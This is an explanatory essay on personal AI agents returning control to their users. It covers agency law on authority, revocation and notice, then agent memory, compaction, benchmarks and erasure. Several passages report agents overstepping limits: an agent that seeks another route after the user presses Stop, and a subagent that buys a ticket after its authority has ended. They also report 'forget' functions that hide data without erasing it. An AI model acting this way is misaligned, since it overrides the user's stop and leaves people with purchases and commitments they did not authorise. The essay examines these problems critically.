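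DeMott, who as the Restatement's Reporter was responsible for drafting it, argues in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* that a program that enters into transactions by itself therefore has the same legal status as a typewriter or a fax machine. If it malfunctions, even in a way nobody anticipated, the consequences for its user are the same as with any other faulty machine. An employer can sometimes avoid liability for an employee who went off on a "frolic" of his own, but a user can't make that argument about software. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, likewise treats an "electronic agent" as its user's tool.

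In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) describes this as the apparent consensus but points out that "at present" leaves room for a different rule later. He also notes that the Restatement cites a single article for its position and none of the earlier scholarship against it. Samir Chopra and Laurence White, however, have argued for treating some programs as agents, and Matthew Scherer observes that agency law already expects agents to use discretion and sometimes to defy instructions. An article in Communications of the ACM argues that agent status would protect users and the people they deal with, and would not mainly grant rights to programs.

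Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt also quotes, objects that agency law stops helping when a system does something its user never wanted, because a principal is not liable for acts outside the agent's authority. Suppose the subagent watching fares ignores its $400 limit and buys a $900 ticket. If the subagent is Dana's tool, she is responsible for the mistake. If it is legally her agent, she can argue that it had no authority to spend so much, and the airline would then have a claim only against a program with no money. The practical difference may be small here, because an airline that sells through Dana's own account has good reason to think it is dealing with Dana.

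More recent criticism concerns the agent's duties to its user. *AI Agents are not ready* argues that AI agents don't fit the law's picture of one principal and one agent, because trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape what an AI agent does. It also argues that AI agents can't fulfil an agent's duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. Kolt uses agency law to analyse the problems of AI agents but does not claim that it applies to them directly.

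Dana is responsible for what her software does, and the company that provides it is responsible to her under their contract and consumer law. The company could also be her agent, since the law treats a company as a person, but only if it agreed to act on her behalf and under her control. The rules for human agents are still a sensible model for what the software should do when she takes over.

### When the authority ends

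An agent acts with actual authority if, at the time, it reasonably believes from what the principal has said or done that the principal wants it to act. Ending the authority today therefore doesn't undo an acceptance the agent sent with authority last week.

Under § 3.10 of the Restatement, either side can end the agent's authority regardless of any earlier agreement, and the authority ends once the other side has notice. Williston, in the older treatise *The Law Of Contracts*, adds that either side can do this even when it breaches a contract between them. A provider could hold Dana to a twelve-month subscription, but its software would have no authority to act for her once the provider had notice that she had ended it.

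Human agents get notice that their authority has ended from a letter or a phone call. With software, someone has to decide which signals count as notice. Dana might press Stop in the browser, as in Google's example, and the agent might look for another way to finish the task. A human assistant who did this could claim authority to continue only by showing that it was reasonable to take "stop" to mean "stop using the browser". An agent that can't tell whether Dana meant that or "stop the whole task" should pause everything and ask her.

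Authority can also end without a message. Under § 3.09, it ends when circumstances change so much that the agent should conclude the principal would no longer consent. In the example from the beginning, Dana bought a ticket for $430, and two days later the subagent bought a second one. If the confirmation of her purchase was in the mailbox the agent reads, a careful human agent would have known that the job was over. The subagent's instruction to buy below $400 was still on record, but Dana's reason for giving it was gone. A personal agent could apply the same test before any action authorised long ago, by looking for signs that the user has already done the job or changed plans.

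A similar rule applies to death and incapacity. Under the Restatement, a principal's death ends the agent's authority only once the agent has notice of it. Loss of mental capacity ends it only once the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has found the principal incapable. All US states let people sign a durable power of attorney, which stays in force through incapacity. A personal agent that works from schedules may keep paying bills for weeks after its user dies if nobody tells it about the death, and it then hands control to an heir who knows even less than Dana does.

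A power given as security protects its holder or a third party rather than the person who granted it, and it survives revocation. If Dana borrows money and allows the lender to sell her shares if she fails to repay, she can't later cancel that permission. Sections 3.12 and 3.13 let it continue if she becomes incapacitated and, if her death doesn't end the debt, after she dies. It ends when she repays the loan, when the lender gives it up, or when using it becomes illegal or impossible. Such a power must protect a property right or secure a duty outside the agency itself, so a provider can't turn an ordinary permission to read mail or pay bills into one by calling it "irrevocable". But an agent that arranged a loan for Dana may have helped to create one, and the handover brief should list it as a power she can't revoke at will.

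Under § 3.15, an agent may appoint a subagent only with authority to do so, and remains responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. As Kolt explains, that authority normally comes from the principal's consent. Without consent, an agent may appoint a subagent in an emergency, to protect the principal's interests when it can't reach the principal. A cheap flight isn't an emergency, so Dana's agent needed her consent to start the fare watch.

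The Restatement treats the relationship between subagent and principal as an agency in its own right. If the rule on notice applies to it in the same way, the subagent keeps its authority until it has notice of the revocation, even if the main agent has already been notified. Stopping the subagent technically is a separate task, but the legal rule suggests that the main agent should pass on the revocation and get confirmation before shutting down.

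### What other people may still believe

Ending actual authority settles matters between Dana and her agent, but not with the landlord, who may not know the authority has ended. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) criticises computer science for paying too little attention to such third parties, who are central to agency law.

Higgins, in *The Effect of Insanity on Agency Transactions*, gives an example. A collector who will be away asks a friend to bid up to £75 for a table at an auction, and tells the auctioneers about the arrangement. The day before the sale, the collector finds a similar table elsewhere and writes to the friend to call it off. The friend goes anyway and gets the table for £40, thinking the collector will be pleased with the price. The friend no longer has authority to bid, but the collector still has to pay because he never told the auctioneers he had called it off.

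The friend had apparent authority, which is the power to bind a principal because a third party reasonably believes the agent is authorized. Under § 3.11, it continues after actual authority ends, until the third party can no longer reasonably hold that belief. The belief must be traceable to something the principal said or did. H2O's *Apparent Authority* (2024), part of an open casebook, points out that an agent can't create apparent authority by claiming to have authority.

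One of DeMott's cases, *CSX Transportation v Recovery Express* (2006), shows how much the principal's conduct matters. A man used an email address at Recovery Express's domain to order old railway cars as scrap. He took them away, and his cheque for nearly $116,000 bounced. The seller sued Recovery Express, which had let him use its office and email, but the seller lost. An email address shows some connection with a company but not permission to buy railway cars for it. The court remarked that if an email address were enough, a night watchman could sign the same contracts as the president.

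In *Kidd v Thomas A. Edison, Inc.* (1917), the company had sent an agent to hire singers for recitals that promoted its recordings, with secret instructions to promise payment only out of each recital's income. The agent promised ordinary, unconditional fees instead. The company owed the singers the full amount because they had no reason to suspect a limit that was unheard of in their business. Dana runs the same risk if she tells the landlord to arrange the renewal with her assistant. A private rule in her settings, such as "never accept more than a 3% increase", may not protect her, because the landlord can't see it.

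However, third parties can't assume that an agent has authority to agree to everything in a document. H2O's *Agency Law* reproduces *Koricic v Beverly Enterprises*, in which a man signed the papers to admit his mother to a nursing home in Nebraska. One of them was an optional agreement to take disputes to arbitration and give up the right to sue. The state's supreme court found that he had authority to sign what the home required for her admission, but not the optional agreement. The home couldn't rely on apparent authority either, because the mother had done nothing to suggest that he could waive her rights.

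A Pennsylvania case in the same casebook ended differently. A blind man told a nurse that his wife should sign his admission papers, and he stayed in the room while she read and signed them. He had given her express authority in front of the home's employee, so the court rejected the argument that her signature did not count. For Dana, permission to renew the lease probably covers the terms needed for a renewal, but it may not cover an optional clause that the landlord added and the agent accepted.

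A principal can also become liable by staying silent, even if the agent never had authority. Under § 2.05, someone who knows that another person wrongly believes in an agent's authority, and may act on that belief, must take reasonable steps to correct it. Reading the handover brief could put Dana in this position, because she would learn from it that the landlord is counting on her. She then couldn't safely stay silent while he turns other tenants away.

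According to Williston, a principal must directly notify everyone who has dealt with the agent, but a public announcement is enough for people who only knew that the agent existed. If the agent had authority for just one act, its power ends with that act and nobody needs notice. A personal agent can make direct notice much easier by keeping a list of the people it has written to on the user's behalf. For everyone else, an automatic reply from the agent's address might replace a newspaper notice, although that is an analogy and not an established rule.

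### Who pays when nobody was told

Two old English cases show who bears the loss when no one sends a notice. In *Drew v Nunn* (1879), Nunn had let his wife order goods on credit from Drew while Nunn was well. He then became insane, in the language of the time, and while he was in a mental home she ordered boots and shoes that she didn't pay for. Nunn later recovered, which makes the case a kind of handback, and the Court of Appeal made him pay.

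The three judges reached the same result for different reasons. Brett thought the illness had ended the wife's authority, but he also thought that when one of two innocent people must suffer, the loss should fall on the one whose statements caused the trouble. Cotton did not decide whether her authority had ended, because Drew could rely on the arrangement until he heard otherwise. Bramwell believed that an illness of this degree had not ended her authority.

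In *Yonge v Toynbee* (1910), Toynbee had hired solicitors to defend him against a defamation claim, but he lost his mental capacity before the claim formally began. Unaware of this, the solicitors filed a defence. After his incapacity was discovered, the Court of Appeal ordered them to pay the other side's wasted costs themselves. It relied on a rule from 1857 that anyone who acts for another implicitly promises that they have authority to do so. An agent who is honestly mistaken about that authority is still liable. According to the Law Gazette, this promise applies to every agent, not only solicitors, unless the agent disclaims it or the other side knows that the authority is missing.

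So both outsiders recovered their money, Drew from the principal and Yonge from the agents. Higgins criticises the reasoning in both cases because the judges used "authority" for two different things, the principal's permission and the agent's power to bind the principal. He proposes separating the two. If the permission has ended but the power remains, the principal pays the outsider and can claim from the agent. If both have ended, the agent pays and can claim from the principal only for any benefit the principal received.

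An Australian case that Higgins discusses, *McLaughlin v Daily Telegraph* (1904), shows how far a returning principal can undo deals made on his behalf. A woman had sold her husband's shares under an invalid power of attorney while he was insane. After he recovered, the High Court ordered the companies to register him again as the owner of the same number of shares. But a principal who rejects a deal can't also keep what it brought in, and the husband had agreed to account for any benefit he had received from the sales.

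American law has since moved closer to *Drew*. Under the Restatement, incapacity now ends an agent's authority only when the agent has notice of it, so Toynbee's solicitors would still have had authority. English courts have kept the older rule but still disagree about how it applies to costs. *An Unwarranted Approach* (Warents, 2025) argues that several recent decisions against solicitors who lacked authority rest on the wrong legal basis.

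Neither case fits a personal agent well. A court could make the solicitors pay because they were legal persons with money. Software has neither legal personality nor assets, so the loss would fall on Dana, the provider or the landlord. Because the Restatement treats programs as tools, Dana is the most likely to pay first. If the software kept acting because the provider ignored her instruction to stop, she would then have to recover the money from the provider, whose terms of service might limit its liability. Solicitors who may have to pay for acting without authority have good reason to check that they still have it, but a provider that never pays has less reason to make sure a revocation reaches every schedule and subagent.

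### What the agent owes when it leaves

An agent also has duties to the principal that matter most at the end. Under § 8.11 of the Restatement, it must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that it knows or should know, if they matter to its work or the principal would want them. Section 8.12 requires it to keep and present accounts of the principal's money and property. Under § 8.05, it may not use the principal's property or confidential information for its own purposes or anyone else's. Section 8.05 has no time limit, unlike the rule against competing with the principal, which applies only while the agency lasts.

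Kolt points out that it is unclear what an AI agent "knows" or "should know". For a handback, the simplest answer is to treat the agent as knowing everything in the records it can search. If the insurance policy is in Dana's mail, her agent should know that it covers dental treatment, whether or not the agent opened the policy. Kolt also mentions that a provider might use people's confidential information for marketing or to train new models. By analogy with § 8.05, Dana's decision to leave would not give the provider permission to use her information in these ways.

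Several other bodies of law set out more fully what has to happen at the end:

| Who is leaving | What goes back | Work that can't wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Holder of a power of attorney, under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act | An account, if the principal asks for it | No general duty to continue |
| Guardian of someone's property, in many US states | A final account to the court, and the property | The guardian keeps the property safe until handing it over |
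| Lawyer, under the American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.16(d) | Papers, property and unearned fees | Reasonable steps to protect the client, including time to find another lawyer |
| Person carrying out a mandate, under the German Civil Code | Information, an account, and everything received | The person continues if delay is dangerous and the principal has died or become incapable |

The Uniform Power of Attorney Act (2006), a model law that many US states have adopted, requires the agent to keep a record of all receipts, payments and transactions. If the principal asks to see the records, the agent must provide them within 30 days, or explain the delay and provide them within another 30. This helps someone who suspects that something is wrong more than it helps Dana, who doesn't know what to ask for.

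A guardian has to account without waiting for such a request, and the account has to balance:

$$\text{opening balance}+\text{money received}-\text{money paid out}=\text{closing balance}$$

Suppose Dana had $5,000 when the agent took over. According to the agent's records, she has since received $24,500 and spent $25,100, so she should have $4,400 left. Her bank shows $4,010. The missing $390 could well be a plane ticket that the subagent bought after the agent wrote its brief. Unlike a read-back, this comparison can reveal what the brief left out, because the bank's figure doesn't come from the agent. It works only for money, because an unfiled insurance claim or a promise to the landlord changes neither the expected balance nor the actual one.

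The Model Rule for lawyers is the closest of the four to a good handback. It applies whether the lawyer withdraws or the client dismisses them, and the official commentary extends it to unfair dismissals. The lawyer loses the authority to act but still has to hand over the file and limit the harm the change could cause. When a user cancels, a provider could follow the same rule by giving them a complete brief and enough time to read it. Google instead cuts off users' access to Spark while tasks are still running.

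English courts also separate authority from the rest of the relationship. In *Blankley v Central Manchester*, a client lost mental capacity during a lawsuit. The High Court accepted that this ended the solicitor's authority at once but found that it did not end their contract, as *Client's Incapacity and Solicitor's Retainer* (Smith, 2014) reports. The Court of Appeal agreed a year later, according to *Recognising the practicalities in Blankley* (Solicitors Journal, 2015).

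A Stop button could work the same way. It would end the agent's power to write to the landlord or spend money, but the agent would still answer Dana's questions and prepare her accounts. She could then stop it in a hurry without losing her only source of information about what it has promised.

### Business that can't wait

German law covers the period between an agent stopping work and the principal taking over. A person carrying out a mandate (an unpaid agreement to handle someone's affairs) normally may not quit when the principal can't make other arrangements. If the mandate ends because the principal has died or lost capacity, the agent must continue anything that would be dangerous to postpone until an heir or legal representative can take over. Most of these rules also apply to people paid to manage someone's affairs.

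The duty to continue doesn't apply when the principal revokes the mandate. That makes sense if a principal who says "stop" can deal with urgent business herself, which Dana can do only if she knows about it.

Her agent should still stop when she says so, but it can tell her about the Friday deadline, because telling her requires no authority to deal with anyone else. If she has become seriously ill, the German rule is a better guide. The agent could ask the landlord for more time and contact the person she has named for emergencies. It should not sign, because signing would commit her to another term when the aim is only to keep her choices open until someone can make them.

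### Dana's lease and flight

Whether the lease binds Dana depends first on what permission she gave the agent. If it showed her the email and she tapped "approve", she authorised the acceptance, even if she has since forgotten. If she gave only general permission to handle the renewal, it depends on whether that permission could reasonably be read to cover accepting these terms. If she gave no permission, the landlord would need to rely on apparent authority, which must come from her own conduct, such as introducing the agent to him as her assistant or letting it arrange repairs from her mailbox for months without objecting.

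Even an authorised email may not be a finished contract. Many US states require a signed document for longer leases, often those of more than a year, and under § 3.02 an agent also needs the principal's signed, written authorisation where the law requires one. An electronic signature can count. The landlord's insistence on paper might also mean that neither side intended to be bound until both had signed. But if he turned other tenants away because he trusted the email, a court might not let Dana use the lack of a signed document to avoid the lease. She should ask a local lawyer before she tells him she is free to withdraw. These doubts will hardly matter once she signs, so she should read the terms before Friday, including any the agent conceded.

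The flight is a simpler case, but worse for Dana. The airline sees a booking from her account, paid for with her details, and does not know that software made it, so a notice that her agent has stopped acting would mean little. To prevent the purchase, she has to stop the subagent and cut off its means of payment. If it can pay from her bank account, she should also tell the bank that it is no longer authorised to do so. Under Regulation E, the US rules on electronic transfers, a customer who has given someone else access to an account generally remains responsible for that person's transfers until she tells the bank that those transfers are no longer authorised. The rule refers to persons, so how it applies to software is uncertain, but she loses nothing by telling the bank.

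The user has to cancel the monthly transfer separately with the bank, because the agent set it up while it still had authority. Choosing a new agent doesn't dismiss the old one either. Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a new power of attorney leaves an earlier one in force unless the new one revokes it. A person who switches from one company's agent to another's should likewise assume that the old permissions still work.

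Dana should also contact the landlord, the dentist and the insurer herself, because they have all dealt with the agent. If it wrote to them from her own address, the landlord can't follow a request to ignore its messages, because they look exactly like hers. OpenAI plans to give each dot a separate address, which would let her tell him which address to stop trusting. Without one, she could phone him and agree that, from now on, no change to the lease counts until the two of them have spoken.

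## What an agent's memory keeps, loses and can give back

Dana has to find out what the agent told the landlord before she can correct what he believes. Her handover brief, the list of people the agent has written to, and the accounts of its actions that it owes her all depend on its memory.

*Agent memory* (Rijo, 2026) explains that a language model answers each request from the text in its context window (the limited amount it can take in at once) and keeps nothing afterwards. Other software has to save notes and show them to the model later. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) describes an AI system that remembers someone as one designed to read selected notes. If a note leaves something out, the agent will act as if it never happened, unless it searches for the original record.

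### One remark about the windows

In the second month, Dana writes to her agent, "I'd like to stay another year if he replaces the windows." The agent needs this remark months later, when the landlord offers a renewal.

At first the whole sentence is in the context window, but it can't stay there. If Dana gets 40 emails a day of 200 words each, seven months of mail comes to about 1.7 million words, more than most models can read at once. Models also get worse at using a detail when a lot of other text surrounds it, even before the window is full.

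Long-running agents therefore use compaction, which replaces a long working record with a shorter summary. The summary of Dana's second month might read "Dana wants to renew the lease", which is nearly right but omits the condition. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Your Agent's Memory Is a Software Supply Chain* warns of summaries that drop an important constraint without anyone noticing.

The risk grows with each round. Suppose the agent compacts its record once a week, and each new summary keeps a given detail 95% of the time. The chance that the detail is still there after 30 weeks is

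$$0.95^{30}\approx 0.21$$

Real losses are less regular than this, because a detail that seemed important enough to keep in one summary will probably be kept in the next. But a condition about windows may not seem important until the renewal arrives.

Agents can avoid this chain of summaries by saving notes outside the context window. Rijo divides this process into capture, storage, retrieval and maintenance, and the agent can lose or distort Dana's remark at each step.

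During capture, the user asks the system to remember something, or a model picks out what seems worth keeping. The agent might file the remark under preferences, as "likes current flat". Some systems also save things the user never said. According to Mozilla's *Memories in Smart Window*, a help page for a Firefox feature, someone who looks at vegan recipes and restaurants might get the memory "Prefers vegan recipes and cuisine", though that person may only be cooking for a guest. If Dana looked up removal firms for her sister, a similar system could infer that Dana was moving.

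A memory system may keep its own note after deleting the user's words that the note was based on. Amazon's AgentCore Memory, a service for developers, keeps raw conversation events for 30 days by default and builds long-term memories from them. With that setting, Dana's sentence would be gone by the time the renewal came, and only the system's version would be left. An agent that keeps its notes in files may not load all of them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads the index of its saved notes at the start of each session, but only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes. Anything further down still exists, but the agent has to look for it.

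Retrieval returns notes that seem relevant. Many systems store each note with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so a search for "lease renewal" can find a note about "staying in the flat". But if the agent filed its note about the windows under repairs, that note may rank too low in the search to reach the model.

Maintenance means updating, merging and removing notes. If the landlord emails that he will replace the windows in October, the agent may merge his email with Dana's remark into the note "windows replaced". A note may also be accurate when the agent writes it and become outdated later. In the sixth month Dana applies for a job in another city and doesn't mention it, so the agent still has a note that she wants to stay.

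Illingworth (2026) describes a real case of this kind in *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*. He had told his research tool to bring him only peer-reviewed work. Much of the useful work in his field later moved to preprints and company white papers, but the tool kept filtering these out for months. He saw no error message, and for a while he was flattered that colleagues kept sending him papers. Dana has the same difficulty noticing the effect of any old instruction that makes her agent ignore something.

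The basic design of agent memory predates the products. In 2023, *Generative Agents*, by researchers at Stanford and Google, gave 25 simulated characters a running record of observations, which software searched by recency, importance and relevance. The same year, a Berkeley team's MemGPT treated the context window like a computer's main memory and moved text between it and slower storage. Developers can now buy or install ready-made memory systems. Anthropic's memory tool, released in September 2025, lets a model create, edit and delete files in a directory that the developer controls. Cloudflare's Agent Memory, in private beta since April 2026, sorts the information it extracts into facts, events, instructions and tasks.

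### Compaction and files that a person can read

A compacted summary is written for the model that will continue the work, and the user may never see it. The developer whose handover notes end with "undocumented gotchas" stopped relying on compaction because, when he came back to a session, he couldn't easily tell what the summary had kept or discarded, or which assumptions had survived. He now reads and corrects the agent's handoff file before a new session starts from it.

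If Dana's agent kept such a file, she could spot "Dana wants to renew" and add "only with new windows" before the agent accepted anything. She could make corrections like this every month instead of once at the end, which would also keep her informed. But a file helps only if the user reads it, and it can omit the same things a compacted summary omits.

*Agent-Controlled Forgetting for Tool-Using Agents* (Franke, 2026) tests an alternative that lets the agent undo the shortening. The agent chooses tool results it has already read, such as a long log, and replaces each with a short note. The exact original goes into an archive, and the agent can restore it later. The software never shortens the user's instructions this way. Dana's remark would stay as she wrote it, and a note would replace the landlord's long email.

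In one debugging case, the method cut the final prompt from 912,492 tokens (the word fragments that models process) to 231,951 and the estimated cost from about $4.38 to less than $1.50, but the work took 17% longer. In another pair of runs the method saved nothing, and an earlier trial produced lower-quality work. A few programming cases can't show how well the method works over months. For a handback, the archive matters more than the savings because it would let Dana check a summary against the original.

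Keeping more notes doesn't necessarily help an agent, or a user such as Dana, who would rather inherit a few files than hundreds. Illingworth cites an Anthropic report from November 2026 in which two models played the video game Pokémon Red. One kept 413 memory files and won one badge, while the other kept nine and won four. The models may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the extra files caused the worse result. An internal Anthropic test that Rijo describes also suggests this. Clearing old tool results improved performance by 29%, and adding the memory tool as well raised the improvement to 39%.

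### What the benchmarks measure

Researchers compare memory systems using benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Most test a model with questions about long conversations. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) summarises the main ones. LongMemEval uses histories of about 115,000 tokens, in which some facts change. It also includes questions whose answer isn't in the history, which the model should decline to answer. BEAM's histories run to 10 million tokens, more than Dana's seven months of mail.

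Facts change only a little in the older tests. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) notes that LongMemEval spreads its updates over at most two sessions and PersonaMem over at most three, and proposes a benchmark with many more updates and deletions. *When Does Memory Help?* introduces MERIT, a benchmark that checks what the agent did instead of what it answered, using software to inspect the state of a simulated world at the end of each task. In the hard version, some value has changed and the agent has to act on the latest one. An agent that could recite Dana's new account number but still paid from the old account would fail.

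Old information can be worse than none. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, reports these scores from a test of agents after the facts had been reversed:

| Memory | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Keeps every entry and only adds new ones | 0.21 |
| Lets the latest entry override earlier ones | 0.21 |
| None | 0.31 |

The middle row is surprising because overriding old entries looks like the obvious remedy. Perhaps overriding helps only if the system receives the new fact and recognises which old entry it replaces. Neither condition holds for Dana's job application. The scores don't mean that agents are better off without memory, because a complete reversal is an extreme case and most facts about a person stay the same in most months.

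*PM-Bench* (2026) and *TriggerBench* (2026) test language models on prospective memory, the psychologists' term for remembering to do something later. This is harder than answering a question such as "when is the lease due?", because the question is itself a reminder. On the Friday, the agent has to remember without being asked. Some intentions depend on a time, like the signature, and others on an event, like buying the ticket when the fare drops. After a handback, Dana has to remember all of them.

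These benchmarks test whether an agent can use its memory, but not whether a person can. The survey of 435 papers on always-on agents that Bronsdon cites found that researchers had focused more on accumulating and retrieving information than on governing, recovering or giving it up. HEAMS, a newer testing tool from Mozilla and the Canadian AI institute Mila, is broader. According to *Your AI agent remembers. Can you trust it?*, their December 2026 press release, it scores performance, efficiency, privacy, security and users' control over their data. A system could do well on all five and still leave its user unable to run her own affairs.

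A benchmark for handback would have to score how well the person can take over from the agent. Researchers could let an agent run someone's affairs for several months, switch it off, and give the person only what the memory system exports. They would then ask the person what is due, what is already paid and who expects to hear from them, and check the answers against mail and bank records.

### Making the record usable for Dana

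An export of raw notes would give Dana statements such as "wants to renew" without any way to judge them. She needs provenance, the record of where each item came from. For the lease, a usable record might look like this:

| Entry | Kind | Source | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay another year if he replaces the windows | Dana's own words | Her message | 9 June |
| Windows to be replaced in October | Landlord's promise | His email | 2 September |
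| Dana wants to renew | Agent's inference | Her message of 9 June | 20 November |
| Renewal accepted | Commitment | Agent's email | 24 November |
| Signed copy to the landlord by Friday | Open obligation | Landlord's reply | 25 November |

Because both lines are there, Dana can see that the third leaves out the condition in the first. She can also see that nobody has recorded new windows. The dates show that the agent relied on a wish more than five months old.

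Separating the user's words from the agent's inferences is important because they look alike once a system has summarised them. In *A Durable Synthesis of You*, Gaertner (2026) makes this point about a Google demonstration in which a user moves a block of text about themselves from another assistant into Gemini. Software assembled that text from months of asides, so it contains what a system inferred the person meant. If Dana passed such a text to a new agent, the agent could mistake an old guess for something she had said.

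Labels alone don't make an agent careful. The Agentic AI Foundation's article describes tests at the company Arcade.dev in which agents received stored context written by another agent. A warning about the context's origin reduced one kind of contamination from 88.8% to 33.3%. An agent should therefore check an important note again before acting on it. Microsoft's *Remember, Retrieve, Revalidate-or Forget?* makes this check a separate operation and requires designers to decide which source is authoritative. That source is the bank for Dana's balance, the landlord's written offer for the rent, and Dana herself for her wish to stay, so the agent would have to ask her about that.

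Two entries can conflict without either being wrong. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tests agents on such conflicts. Dana may have told her agent in July to cut her spending, then said in September that she would never give up her flat. The agent should return both statements with their dates and let her choose.

Commitments also need their own list, separate from preferences. Dana can change her mind about aisle seats without telling anyone, but she has to tell the landlord if she changes her mind about the lease. If the two are stored together, she might delete all the agent's notes about her taste in flats and, with them, her only record that it accepted the renewal, while the landlord still has his copy. Cloudflare's separate category for tasks comes close to such a list.

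### Export, import and correction

The main providers let users see and move part of what their assistants remember. The arrangements below are mostly for chatbots, which have had memory longer than personal agents have.

| Provider | What it remembers | What users can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Details a user asked it to save, and insights from past chats | Export chats; delete chats and memories |
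| Google (Gemini) | Saved information and past chats | Import chat files or a memory summary from another assistant |
| Anthropic (Claude) | A separate memory for each project | Export chats; edit the memory summary; import one |
| Meta (Meta AI) | Details from conversations | Import chat files; delete details in settings or by request |

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude also have a temporary mode that neither reads nor adds to memory. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) distinguishes two things a departing user might want to take: the transcripts of past chats and the profile the assistant has built from them. Neither is a list of open obligations, so even if Dana downloaded every conversation with her agent, she would still have to find the landlord's deadline in them.

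Users also can't easily choose which parts to transfer. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, built an open-source tool called Selective Memory to show that users could have that choice. The tool runs entirely on the user's device. It reads a file exported from ChatGPT or Claude and uses keywords and patterns to flag conversations that may be sensitive, such as those about health or money. The user decides what to keep or redact, and the tool writes a clean file for the next service. For now, users have to install the programming language Python and review conversations one by one, and few would review seven months of conversations that way.

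An exported file has its own risks. Tech and Social Cohesion warns that where people live under surveillance or the threat of arrest, a readable archive on a phone could endanger its owner at a checkpoint. Most users face more ordinary dangers, such as losing a laptop, but an export from a personal agent could also include bank details and other people's letters.

European law gives users rights that don't depend on a provider's settings. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can get a copy of their personal data (Article 15), have mistakes corrected (Article 16) and, in many circumstances, have data erased (Article 17). A company normally has a month to respond. Article 20 also lets people receive data in a machine-readable format and pass it to another service. This right covers only data that the person "provided" and that the company processes by consent or under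 a contract. Regulators' guidance counts data observed from someone's use of a service as provided, but not conclusions the company has drawn. If Dana lived in France, she could demand her remark about the windows in a machine-readable format, but she would have to rely on Article 15 for a copy of the inference that she wants to renew. California law also gives residents rights to see, correct and delete personal information, which includes inferences used to build a profile.

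Regulators have only begun to apply these rules to agents. According to Unless' *What your agent remembers, and for how long* (2026), a July 2026 note by the French data protection authority and France's AI and digital council lists persistent memory among four areas of risk. The note is exploratory and sets no requirements.

### Forgetting and erasing

An agent told to "forget" an item may only stop using it, without erasing it. SurrealDB's *Forgetting memories*, the documentation for one commercial memory system, explicitly distinguishes the two. By default, a request to forget makes matching entries expire, so they no longer appear in the agent's searches. Erasing the content is a separate operation.

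In autumn 2026 a claim circulated that one personal agent's "Forget" function hid messages from the user without erasing them. A press release from Mila and Mozilla repeats the claim and attributes it to an investigation, but names neither the agent nor the publication. The release links to a news report for the other incident it mentions, but not for this one. Time published an investigation of Meta's Muse in the same month, but that doesn't establish that the release means Muse. Meta promises that users can tell Muse to "forget" specific things it has learned, which leaves open whether the data are erased. The claim is plausible because at least one memory system works this way by default, but it is unconfirmed for any named product.

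There is better evidence of a related problem, which is that deleted information can survive in summaries. Rojas (2026), in *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation*, reports from OpenAI's help pages that a memory summary built from a chat can outlast the deleted chat by 30 days. *Your AI agent's memory is a privacy risk*, a blog post about research presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports that reducing conversations to key facts made private information 76% less likely to leak, but that copies remained recoverable 20% of the time after the source was deleted. Summaries protect privacy by holding less detail, but they also create copies that the user may not know about. If Dana deletes her remark about the windows, "Dana wants to renew" may survive in three other places. To erase an item fully, the agent has to trace it through every summary and search index, which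 again requires provenance.

Models also differ in how well they forget on request. ForgetBench multiplies a score for forgetting by a score for remaining useful. Among mid-2026 models, GPT-5.5 scored 90.6, Claude Fable 5 78.2 and Grok 4.20 65.5. A result of 78 could come from perfect usefulness and 78% forgetting, or from about 88% on both, so Dana can't tell from the combined score how much a model would still disclose.

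Removing a fact from a trained model is harder than deleting it from an agent's memory. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Hughes, 2026) describes a Microsoft study in which a model passed standard tests of forgetting but still revealed the supposedly forgotten information in response to different questions and strategic prompts. This affects Dana only if the provider has trained a model on her conversations. Muse users can opt out of that training, and those who want to are best off doing so at the start.

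Companies already struggle to erase ordinary records. On the software company Waxell's blog, Kelly summarises a European review of the right to erasure from February 2026, in which 32 authorities questioned 764 organisations and nine authorities opened or continued formal investigations. One recurring problem was that some organisations anonymised data badly instead of deleting it.

### Whether the agent should keep its memory

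The case for keeping the memory is mainly practical. If Dana wants help again in a few months, an agent that kept its notes would already have the details of her insurer, her landlord and the history of the lease. She may also need to ask what the agent promised, or to prove it in a dispute. Even Gaertner, who is critical of how companies market memory, accepts that not having to explain everything again is a relief for someone with a lot to manage.

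But the notes also contain information about other people. Time's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) reports that internal instructions have Muse map its users' contacts, including people who don't use Muse. Dana's landlord and dentist never agreed to let a company keep notes on them after Dana has left. Storage can also fail. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) reports that Meta employees worried Muse might be mixing up conversations from different accounts. This was a concern, not a finding, but data can't end up in someone else's conversation after the company has erased it.

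The other objection, stale beliefs, weakens the argument from convenience. After six months of running her own affairs, Dana may have a new bank, flat and dentist. An agent that resumed with its old notes would be in the same position as the agent that scored 0.21. It would also be confident, so it might not ask her what had changed.

Both sides have a point, but they would have less to disagree about if Dana kept the record herself. *Memory should be sovereign, and measurable* (Downes, 2026) quotes a similar proposal from Mozilla, that memory "should live with you" and the user should decide what any given agent may release. Meta has announced a version of Muse for later in 2026 that takes a step in this direction by encrypting all of a user's data with a key that only the user holds.

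For a final handback, the agent could give Dana the dated record and stop acting on it, but keep a copy to answer her questions until the lease is signed and the insurer has paid. The provider would then erase its copy, including the summaries, unless she chose otherwise. If she later hired an agent again, she could give it the old file and ask it to check with her whether each preference still holds. Asking whether she still wants to stay in the flat would have been unnecessary in June, but she could answer in a few seconds.

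## Tests of passing half-finished work to a successor

If Dana gives her old file to a new agent, that agent has to continue from where the first one stopped. In 2026, several research groups tested takeovers in which one AI model finished what another had begun. Their tests can be more exact than the hospital trials, because software can check every step the successor takes.

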